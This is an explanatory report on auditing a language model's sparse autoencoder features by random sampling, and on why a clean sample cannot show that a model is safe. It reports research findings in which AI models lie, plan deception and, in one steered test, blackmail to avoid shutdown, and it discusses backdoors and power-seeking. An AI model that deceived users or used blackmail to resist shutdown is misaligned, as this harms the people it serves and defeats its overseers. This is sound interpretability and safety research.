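# Random sampling of sparse-dictionary features to bound how many are unsafe

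## What a sparse dictionary is and why auditors would sample it

A sparse dictionary is a second trained model that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns, drawn from a learned list that can run to millions of entries. Each entry is called a latent, or feature. Many latents match something a person can recognise, such as a famous bridge, a bug in computer code or text in Arabic script. Some might match things that would worry an auditor, such as an intention to deceive the user. The list is too long to read in full, so the auditor reads a random sample and uses survey statistics to put an upper limit on the share of the whole list that is unsafe. A good result shows that unsafe latents are uncommon on the list, though some may still exist.

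### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer turns every token into a long row of numbers called activations. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, and the simplest audit would check what each neuron responds to. That rarely works for language models, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

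The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A feature here is a concept or variable that the network itself represents, and the working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, though with some interference, where one active feature makes a few others look slightly active too. Interference does little harm when features are sparse (absent from most inputs), because two rare features seldom occur together.

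Elhage and colleagues' opening example trains a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably carry over to full-sized networks, but were much less sure that the geometry would. Language certainly has enough rare features for superposition. For example, people with a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, presumably come up less than once in a million tokens, yet language models have information about them.

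### How the dictionary encodes and rebuilds an activation

If features are directions that outnumber the neurons, an auditor needs some way to recover them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fitted three of these to Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time a mid-sized production model of the AI company Anthropic, at a point halfway through the network. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activations at one token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a firing strength for each latent $i$:

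$$f_i = \max(0,\ \mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_i$ is a learned pattern that the encoder compares with $\mathbf{x}$, and $c_i$ is a learned offset. Taking the larger of zero and the sum, an operation known as ReLU, replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose the comparison gives 4 and the offset is −3: the latent fires with strength 1. If the comparison gives only 2, the sum is −1, ReLU turns it into zero, and the latent does not fire. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from whichever latents fired:

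$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{a} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

In this sum $F$ is the number of latents, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$, and $\mathbf{a}$ is a learned constant. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ towards $\mathbf{x}$ and penalizes the total firing strength, with each strength multiplied by the length of its direction. Without that multiplication, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given token. This sparsity also makes it possible to recover the latents' strengths from $\mathbf{x}$, because recovering a long row of numbers from a much shorter one has no unique answer unless most of the long row is zero.

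The largest of the three dictionaries had 33,554,432 latents, and fewer than 300 of them fired on an average token. About 65 percent were dead, meaning they did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million live ones. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary missed a good part of the activity at that point in the network.

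Templeton and colleagues call the dictionary's entries "features", as much of the field does. Calling them "latents" is clearer for auditors, because an entry may match one feature of the network, blend several, or match none. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features.

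### What an inspector sees of one latent

The displays used to inspect a latent are mostly text. For each latent, Templeton and colleagues show passages from the 20 inputs on which it fires most strongly, with tokens shaded by strength, and provide a larger random set of its firings. Bricken and colleagues' displays also show how often the latent fires, which output tokens it makes more or less likely, and how the model's predictions change when the latent is switched off. A latent's firing rate is the share of tokens in a stated body of text on which it is active.

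Bricken and colleagues closely studied one latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent fired. Only 25 percent of the weakest firings were on Arabic script, compared with 98 percent of the firings above a strength of 5. An auditor who looks only at the top examples will therefore overestimate how specific a latent is. Templeton and colleagues also found that latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were less specific at low strengths, though they argue that strong firings matter most because they have the largest effect on what the model does.

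Text alone also doesn't show whether the network uses the latent, so researchers change the latent's value and observe the effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, ran the rest of the network, and saw its predictions of Arabic characters get worse. Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. An inspector with access to the model can run such tests on any latent, though each test takes time.

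### The plan to check every feature

Developers would like to be able to claim that a model will never deceive or manipulate its users. Behavioural testing can't establish this because it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Elhage and colleagues suggested examining the network's features instead. If a network always produces its behaviour through its features, and an auditor has a complete list of them, then the auditor can check the list to learn something about how the network behaves on untested inputs, including the "unknown unknowns" that no tester would have thought of. They described this as having a "universal quantifier" (the logician's term for "all") over the basic units of the network's computation.

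Elhage and colleagues qualified the idea in a footnote. They wrote that proving a model has no feature for deceptive behaviour is not quite the right goal, since any model that represents the world will also have to represent bad conduct. They thought a better claim would be that such features play no part in certain circuits, the connected groups of features that carry out a computation. So researchers were already unsure what an unsafe feature is when they first proposed looking for one. Elhage and colleagues also noted the practical difficulty that someone who extracts features from a finished network does not know how many there are to find.

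Olah (2023) returned to the plan about eight months later in *Interpretability Dreams*. He observed that machine learning normally deals in averages over a known range of inputs, whereas safety claims concern the worst case on unfamiliar ones. He suggested that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate over, but called this "a vague, highly speculative idea". It required solving superposition and scaling up the analysis, and even then there might be too many features to understand. He hoped features would fall into organised families, so that a person could grasp the list without reading every entry.

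The plan has since appeared in proposals for deciding whether a model may run. Goldowsky-Dill discusses one by the researcher Roger Grosse, a sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy). The developer would monitor "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and go back to a weaker model if they fired more than a handful of times. Goldowsky-Dill asks how anyone would find these features. By definition they almost never fire on ordinary text, and current methods of describing a latent need examples of it firing.

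By 2025 confidence in the exhaustive version of the plan had dropped. That year Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported on trying to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, did almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A classifier restricted to one latent could not fit its training examples, and one with about twenty latents fitted them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this result and negative findings elsewhere. In the discussion that followed, a team member recalled that the early hopes for sparse autoencoders had ideally included a complete decomposition of the model's activity.

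Sam Marks, who had not shared those hopes, commented under the post that many people had valued sparse autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety" and probably had "a big update to make". He did not accept that the probing experiment tested completeness, since even a perfect dictionary might lose to a linear probe on such a task. His objection is methodologically sound, but it does not address the other known faults of dictionaries. The field has not abandoned sparse autoencoders. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that they may be weak at acting on concepts researchers already know but are especially strong at discovering unknown ones. They list auditing among the uses.

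### Why a sample

Even if a dictionary were good enough to be worth checking in full, an inspector who spent five minutes on each of 12 million live latents would need one million hours, or 500 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A large developer could perhaps pay for that once, but it would cover only one dictionary, at one point in one model, with a single reading of each latent. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need roughly a billion live latents before a concept found once in a billion tokens got its own latent. Checking that many at five minutes each would take more than 80 million hours.

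Reading 3,000 latents takes 250 hours, or about six weeks for one person. If the auditor draws them at random, the sample can represent the whole list, as a random sample of voters represents an electorate. Templeton and colleagues used random samples to test whether their latents were easier to interpret than neurons. They examined 50 of each by hand and had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, write and test explanations for 100 of each. They picked all of these at random to avoid biasing the result with handpicked successes. An auditor can count the unsafe latents in a random sample and use that count to compute an upper bound on prevalence, the share of latents in the whole list that are unsafe.

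A bound on prevalence can show that few latents are unsafe. The original plan was to show that no latent is unsafe, which sampling cannot do at any practical sample size. A sample of 3,000 from 12 million contains one latent in every 4,000, so if exactly one latent is unsafe, the sample will miss it 3,999 times out of 4,000. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, the auditor would have to inspect 95 percent of the list. That is 11.4 million latents and 950,000 hours, almost as much work as inspecting the whole list.

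A low upper bound on how many latents are unsafe is reassuring if the worry is that training has left a model with a great many of them. It is much less reassuring if the worry is a single latent that fires on one rare trigger and then changes what the model does, because a random sample will look practically the same whether or not the dictionary contains that latent.

### An invented audit

The rest of this report uses one invented audit as an example. Its results are not evidence about any real model.

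| Quantity | Value in the invented audit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents on the list | 12 million | About the live count that Templeton and colleagues reported for their largest dictionary |
| Latents drawn at random and inspected | 3,000 | Invented; 250 hours at five minutes each |
| Latents found unsafe | 0 | Invented |
| Latents firing on an average token | 100 | Invented; real dictionaries vary |

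With 100 latents firing per token and 12 million in the dictionary, the average latent fires on one token in 120,000, though individual latents can fire far more or less often. Finding no unsafe latents in the sample gives an upper bound of about 0.1 percent, which still allows about 12,000 unsafe latents in the full dictionary. The count of zero also depends on the definition of "unsafe" the inspectors started with and on how well they judged each latent.

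## Deciding what counts as an unsafe feature

An inspector has to mark every latent in the sample safe or unsafe, and different tests can give opposite answers for the same latent. If the worry is deception, an auditor could choose any of these criteria:

- By topic: the latent fires on text about deception.
- By role: the latent fires when the model itself deceives someone.
- By effect: changing the latent's value makes the model produce harmful output.

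### One latent under each criterion

A hypothetical latent fires on stories about liars, such as Pinocchio, con artists and perjurers. It is unsafe by topic because the stories are about deception.

To apply the role criterion, the inspector has the model play a game in which it sometimes lies, and compares the latent's firing on lies and on true statements. If the latent fires equally on both, because everything in the game is about liars, it is safe by role. To apply the effect criterion, the inspector turns the latent up and asks the model ordinary questions. If the model keeps mentioning Pinocchio but its answers stay true, the latent is also safe by effect.

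If no other latent in the sample of 3,000 meets any of the criteria, the audit comes out like this:

| Criterion | Unsafe latents in the sample | Upper bound for the list of 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1 | About 19,000 |
| Role | 0 | About 12,000 |
| Effect | 0 | About 12,000 |

A real sample would probably contain many more latents that are unsafe by topic, since crime, fraud and weapons are common subjects. The topic criterion can also miss an unsafe latent, such as one that fires on innocent text but makes the model lie when amplified.

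### The safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues reported latents for insecure code, bias, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. They called these "safety-relevant", meaning plausibly connected to ways a model could cause harm. They found them mainly by giving the model prompts about a concept and seeing which latents fired most strongly. Often they kept only latents that fired on every prompt in a set and didn't fire on contrasting prompts. They also looked at latents with directions close to that of a latent they had already found, and at latents with a large estimated effect on the model's next word. Because they searched for these latents, the number they found doesn't indicate how common such latents are.

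They then changed the latents' values, a method called steering, as they had with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. With the insecure-code latent at five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a buffer overflow, a bug that lets data spill past the memory set aside for it. Steering with a scam-email latent could get Claude to write a scam that its safety training would normally have prevented. With a secrecy latent at five times its maximum, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user. That latent's top examples include talk of covert operations and anonymous donations, so an inspector reading them would have had little reason to expect Claude to plan a lie.

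Templeton and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of these latents. The training text contains many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, so they expected a model to represent such things. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying in the real world, and thought it more useful to ask when these latents activate. Steering a latent for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum activation produced racist abuse, but they noted that this doesn't mean the model would say such things in normal operation.

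Elhage and colleagues expected this too, so their footnote proposed claiming only that deception features play no part in certain circuits. To support that claim, an auditor would have to find the features about deception and then trace what the network does with each one. On this view, a capable model should have some latents that are unsafe by topic. If an auditor checked an entire dictionary and found none, the dictionary would most likely have missed them.

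### Testing whether a latent fires when the model deceives

The role criterion is closer to the conduct that auditors worry about, and it has been used in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's interpretability tools detected features for concealment and strategic manipulation while early versions of its Mythos model were misbehaving.

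An inspector applying the criterion to thousands of latents needs a usable definition of deception. Some definitions require the speaker to disbelieve what it says, which is hard to establish for a language model. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) avoid assumptions about belief and look at observable behaviour that could mislead. An auditor could make this more precise by counting a statement as a lie if it is false and the model gives the right answer when asked in a neutral setting.

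Inspectors also have to separate lying from the circumstances that produce it. Researchers often get a model to lie by instructing it to, and then look for activity that differs between honest and deceptive instructions. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports a few latents that fire almost exclusively under one kind of instruction. These might track the lie or only the instruction. If a model lies on a share $d_h$ of trials with honest instructions and a share $d_d$ of trials with deceptive ones, and there are equally many of each, the label "the instruction was deceptive" matches "the model lied" on this share of trials:

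$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_h)+d_d\right]$$

If a model never lies under honest instructions and lies 60 percent of the time under deceptive ones, the instruction label is correct for 80 percent of replies, assuming equal numbers of each. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which sets out this calculation, tested linear probes trained on the instruction label. The probes did not consistently rank the model's actual lies above its true answers, and they could distinguish the instructions even when the replies contained no claim that could be true or false.

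A better test varies the role and the statement separately. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this with Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to mislead the crew. Its test set includes impostors who say nothing false and crew members who lie. A latent that fires on false statements from either side is a better candidate for lying than one that fires for impostors whatever they say, which tracks their role. Crew members rarely lie unprompted, so all 1,616 examples of them lying came from telling a model to assert a particular falsehood.

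DeLeeuw and colleagues' results suggest that choosing latents by topic gives a different set from choosing them by role. In their game, a model with a secret identity wins by lying about it, and all 38 models they tried lied at least once. They studied the lies using public dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. Latents with machine-written labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not activate in most of the examples, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. In a second experiment, on insider trading, they looked for the latents whose activation differed most between responses that made the illegal trade and responses that refused. The labels included "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Securities market regulation". Under a loose role criterion, these latents would count as unsafe, although they probably activate on any discussion of trading. DeLeeuw and colleagues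 call the work preliminary, and some models played as few as two games.

The role criterion also needs the model to misbehave during the test, and it might not. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger's explanation that a model may have no plan to seize power if it has never had the chance, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for the jungle, but it might still seize power if the chance came.

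### Testing what a latent does

Changing a latent's value does not require the model to misbehave on its own, and it produces results that reading text cannot. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored 6,800 randomly chosen latents from two Gemma models. Each latent's direction favours certain output words. The input score measures how closely those words match the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly, and the output score measures how much turning the latent up promotes them. Few latents scored high on both. Input scores were high in the early layers and output scores were high in the late ones. Both were low in the middle layers, where Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries. The scores concern single words, so they are only indirect evidence about harmful conduct, but they suggest that a latent's top examples are a poor guide to its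 effects.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a case much closer to an audit, in which researchers tested several latents related to desperation on Claude Haiku 4.5. The latents had similar top examples and favoured words. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use for blackmail. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses to blackmail. Turning up one latent made it blackmail, while turning up any of the others had no effect. The effective latent connected to later latents about acting on desperation, while the others connected to latents about discussing it.

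In a related test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick the latent that would change the model's answer from a small group of similar-looking ones. When it saw only the latents' top examples, its average score was 0.457, where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. When it was also shown their favoured words and downstream connections, the score improved to 0.355. The test used only ten groups, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. Even so, an auditor who wants to know a latent's effect should measure it.

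The choice of test prompts also matters, because prompts restricted to a latent's apparent subject can miss its effects on other subjects. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 latents related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. A latent for opposition to abortion changed the rate of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percent, compared with about 4 percent for a latent about immigration.

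Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's main experiments with public dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1. They reproduced basic steering but found it fragile, with results that varied with the layer, the steering strength and the context. An auditor who can adjust all of these after seeing a result could make many latents look either safe or unsafe.

The direction of the change also matters. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying about its identity. Turning a latent down tests whether the lying depends on it, while turning it up in an otherwise honest model tests whether it can cause lying. A latent can cause lying in an honest model even if existing lying doesn't depend on it, so their result doesn't show that these latents are safe by effect.

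### Harm from combinations

All of these criteria judge latents one at a time, but Segerie argues that individual latents are the wrong thing to judge. He compares features to atoms, because it is hard to judge how dangerous a molecule is from the danger of each atom in it. In his view, a model's dangerous properties are high-level abilities such as hacking or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). Situational awareness might draw on features for the date, the location and the user's needs, each of which is harmless and useful.

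Some evidence suggests that information about deception is spread over many latents. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that, on most datasets, classifiers using the latents of Gemma-2-27B detected deception about as well as classifiers using its raw activations. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single latent could not even fit their training examples of harmful intent. Both results concern detection, though, and one latent can be enough to change the model's behaviour even when the information is spread over many.

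There are far too many combinations of latents for an auditor to check. A list of $n$ latents contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the 3,000 latents in the sample form about 4.5 million pairs, and the full 12 million form about 72 trillion. Larger combinations are even more numerous. The sample includes one in every 4,000 latents but only one in every 16 million pairs, and testing just those pairs, at five minutes each, would take 375,000 hours. The auditor could instead draw 3,000 pairs at random from the whole list. If none were unsafe, the upper bound would again be about 0.1 percent, which would still allow about 72 billion unsafe pairs.

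A further objection is that some of what a network does may not appear on any list of features. The plan to check every feature relies on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which says that everything a network represents corresponds to a direction in its activations, and that each direction has one meaning a person could understand. The success of sparse dictionaries is good evidence that many concepts have directions, but it doesn't show that all do. A network might also use internal bookkeeping, like the counter that tracks repetitions in a computer program, which makes sense only to someone who already understands the program. Behaviour can even serve a goal that is not represented anywhere. Bacteria act in ways that help them reproduce, although nothing inside them represents reproduction. If a model deceived people through many small habits that together misled them, there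 might be no deception feature to find.

Because of these objections, a clean sample can't show that a model is safe. It is still useful, because a single latent can cause harm on its own. One desperation latent was enough to make Haiku blackmail someone, and the sample can bound how many latents have effects like that. The auditor must limit the claim to single latents on the list, tested one at a time, so it doesn't cover harm from latents that are dangerous only in combination or from anything the dictionary doesn't represent.

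### A criterion written before the draw

The auditor should write the criterion down before drawing the sample. Otherwise, someone who comes across the latent for stories about liars can pick whichever definition makes it safe. The effect criterion is the best basis for the count. It is closest to actual harm, and it works even for latents that no one can describe, which a topic criterion would leave unresolved. Topic and role are still worth recording, but they should not decide the count. For the invented audit, the rules could be:

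1. Before inspection, a computer runs the model on 20 fixed prompts, first with the latent untouched and then with it held at its highest value on the reference text. The prompts cover ordinary questions, coding tasks and situations where lying or blackmail would help the model reach a goal.
2. The latent is unsafe if turning it up produces any item on a written list of harms that the untouched model did not produce on the same prompt. The list includes lies to the user, malicious code, threats and practical help with weapons.
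3. If the output is too garbled to judge, the computer repeats the run at half strength.
4. If the inspector is still unsure, a second inspector judges the latent independently. Unless the second inspector is confident that it is safe, it counts as unsafe.

The first rule's limit on strength is a compromise. Values far above the observed maximum can produce behaviour that would never occur in normal use, but under this limit the secrecy latent in Claude 3 Sonnet might be judged safe, since Templeton and colleagues reported its effect at five times the maximum. An auditor who wants a stricter test can choose a higher value, as long as they do so before drawing the sample. Inspectors can also misjudge the outputs, so the bound needs a separate correction.

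The last rule counts unresolved latents as unsafe. The invented audit's result of zero therefore means that the inspectors found no unsafe latents and had no unresolved cases. Ten unresolved latents would have raised the count to ten and the upper bound from 0.1 percent to nearly 0.6 percent.

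## Choosing the list to sample from, and what it leaves out

Before the draw, the auditor also has to fix the sampling list, the exact set of latents to sample from. The bound applies only to that list. In the invented audit, the list contains the 12 million live latents of one dictionary. Other reasonable lists for the same model would give a different prevalence, and each would leave out some of the model's features.

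### The layer

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. They chose the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. A network can spread one feature over several layers. Using the residual stream partly addresses this, because at the midpoint it already contains the output of all the earlier layers. But a dictionary trained there still can't properly represent a feature that later layers help to build, which Templeton and colleagues regard as a fundamental problem.

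The auditor could train dictionaries at more layers and pool them. Suppose a model has 40 layers, with 12 million live latents at each. If the auditor draws 3,000 latents from the pooled list of 480 million and finds none unsafe, the upper bound is again about 0.1 percent, but that allows 480,000 unsafe latents. All of them could be in one layer, where they would make up 4 percent of the latents. A feature that persists from layer to layer would also appear on the pooled list many times. Drawing 3,000 latents from every layer avoids both problems but takes 10,000 hours. Sampling only a middle layer and a late one would be a compromise that takes less time. The late layer is included because Arad and colleagues found that latents in late layers promote particular output words most strongly.

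### Dictionary size

The smallest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco. The next had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents | San Francisco latents | Per million live latents | Per million of all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
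| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Latents for San Francisco make up about the same share of live latents in the largest dictionary as in the smallest, because their number grew almost as fast as the list. An unsafe feature's share could change as the list grows, even though the model stays the same. If a single latent for blackmail stayed single while the list grew from 1 million to 12 million, its share would fall to a twelfth of what it was. If it split into 50, its share would rise from one per million to about four per million.

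*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes many of the extra latents in larger dictionaries as narrower versions of existing ones. A developer could therefore lower the measured share of unsafe latents, even by accident, by training a larger dictionary that splits harmless subjects more finely. Larger dictionaries also add new concepts. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger dictionaries that had no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

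An auditor could group latents with similar directions and sample the groups instead. The bound would then apply to groups and depend on how similar two directions must be to share a group. Sampling individual latents and publishing the size of the dictionary next to the bound is simpler.

### Dead latents and the text that defines them

About 22 million of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary were dead. Including them in the list can make the same result look better. A developer who divided the invented audit's 12,000 possible unsafe latents by all 34 million, instead of by the live ones, could report 0.036 percent rather than 0.1 percent without inspecting any more latents.

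Sampling only live latents is better than sampling from all 34 million, provided the auditor says which text was used to determine that they were live. Drawing the 3,000 from the full list would be more honest, but only about 1,050 of them would be live, so most of the sample would be wasted. If none of the 3,000 were unsafe, the bound of 0.1 percent would still allow about 33,500 unsafe latents on the full list. If those were all live, they would make up nearly 0.3 percent of the live latents.

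Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens to identify dead latents, which is a small sample for an audit. A latent that fires on average once in 100 million tokens has about a 90 percent chance of never firing in that sample, so the auditor would probably remove it from the list. In a billion tokens, it would almost certainly fire at least once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues marked a latent as dead after 20 training batches without a firing, which is about 164,000 tokens. A quick test makes sense for reviving idle latents during training, as they did, but in an audit it would discard far too many latents.

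Whether a latent looks dead depends on the kind of text it is tested on as well as the amount. The training text for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contained no conversations in the format the model uses with its users. A latent that fires only in such conversations would look dead on that text, even if it fired every day in deployment. An auditor should therefore measure firing on text that resembles the model's actual use, such as chats, coding sessions and attempts to misuse the model, and count a latent as live if it fires on any of them.

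The auditor should report the remaining dead latents separately, as untested. Many probably never fire on any input and so do no harm, but some may fire on inputs that the reference text lacks. The invented audit's effect test can't distinguish the two, because it holds each latent at its highest value on the reference text, and a dead latent has no such value.

### Rare concepts often have no latent

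Even a list of every latent in the dictionary would omit features that the dictionary never learned. Templeton and colleagues looked for such gaps by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that named a concept and taking the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

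They then measured how coverage varied with frequency for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. Common names nearly always had a latent, and very rare ones usually did not. In each dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one over the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that threshold is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens.

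How dictionaries learn helps explain this. Training adjusts a latent's direction a little whenever the matching feature is active and the reconstruction is wrong. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for an isolated feature, the average adjustment is proportional to how often the feature is active. So for the same error, a feature active on one token in 10 million gets a thousandth of the average adjustment of a feature active on one in 10,000. The paper proposes a training method that cancels this factor.

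The problem also occurs outside language. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used a collection of bird photographs to look for a latent that matched purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved showed a bird with them, which the paper attributes to the collection having very few such birds.

A dictionary is least likely to have latents for the rarest features, which is a serious problem for a safety audit because unsafe features can be very rare. Scams and slurs are common online, so a large dictionary will probably have latents for them. But a backdoor, which makes a model behave harmfully when it receives a secret trigger, might be active on one token in a billion, or on none of the dictionary's training text.

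The threshold may not apply exactly to concepts like deception, since it comes from the names of things and nobody has shown that deception follows the same curve. Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether frequency in the dictionary's training text or in the model's is what matters, because the two were so similar. If it is the dictionary's, an auditor could fill some gaps by training the dictionary on better-chosen text.

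A dictionary can represent a concept without having a single latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary with no latent for New York City could still represent it by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". The reconstruction would stay accurate, but the hypothetical audit tests latents one at a time, so it would miss an unsafe concept represented this way.

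Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected that finding them all, at every layer, with the methods they had would take much more computing power than training the model did.

### A second training run gives a different list

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers set by a seed. If dictionaries recovered a fixed set of features, the choice of seed would hardly matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each latent in one dictionary with its best counterpart in another, and counted the pair as shared if both the patterns that make them fire and the directions they add had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity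 is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

Only 30 percent of latents were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B with different random seeds. For a smaller dictionary on the small model Pythia 160M, 42 percent were shared. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of latents still appeared in only one dictionary. Unshared latents tended to be those that fired least, although some fired often. Many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in the other dictionary was almost unrelated.

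These figures may be too pessimistic for dictionaries like Anthropic's. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older kind of dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, which uses a ReLU and a penalty on firing strength. But Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and Anthropic's largest had about 250 times as many latents as the one trained on Llama. Nobody has published the overlap for a dictionary of that kind and size.

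In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent in one dictionary reappears in others. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. About 52 percent of latents were stable, meaning that a similar direction appeared in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries. About 10 percent were unstable, with a similar direction in at most 5 percent. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8 percent, where it levelled off. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries. This is much more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, though the models and dictionary sizes differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared latents only by the directions they add.

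Unstable latents fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. Removing the unstable latents did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. This is somewhat reassuring for an auditor, but these results are averages over ordinary text, and a latent that mattered only on a rare trigger would barely change them.

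Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different dictionaries occupy much the same region of activation space. The dictionaries seem to divide that region differently, just as one map of a field can have axes pointing north and east while another has axes pointing north-east and north-west. So a latent with no counterpart in another dictionary doesn't always represent something that dictionary lacks.

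This can still change an audit's count. If a harmful direction lies in such a region, one dictionary might have a single latent that points straight along it and fails the effect test, while another might have two latents that each point partly along it and both pass. An auditor therefore has to treat prevalence as a property of the particular dictionary, not of the model.

### Tests with known features

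Nobody has a full list of a language model's features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data. They built it from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. The most common features were active on about one example in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. They gave each dictionary 3,200 latents, enough for every feature to have one.

All four types of dictionary accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each example and sets the rest to zero. All four types mainly recovered the most common features. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while one of the other types recovered 3 of the 3,200.

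These results show that a dictionary can have a reconstruction score like the 65 percent Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet and still miss most of the features. Even a much better score may not mean that the dictionary has found them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran 200 fits on artificial data in which some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was almost perfect, yet none of the fits recovered the full set of features. The median similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was between 0.5 and 0.7, below the 0.95 threshold for recovery. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with more than 16,000 known features, includes a type of dictionary that improves its reconstruction by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features.

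None of these percentages is an estimate for a real language model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that recovery rates apply only to the artificial data they were measured on and depend on how closely a learned feature must match a true one to count as recovered. Real features may be easier or harder to find than random directions. An auditor can conclude only that good reconstruction is not evidence that the list is complete.

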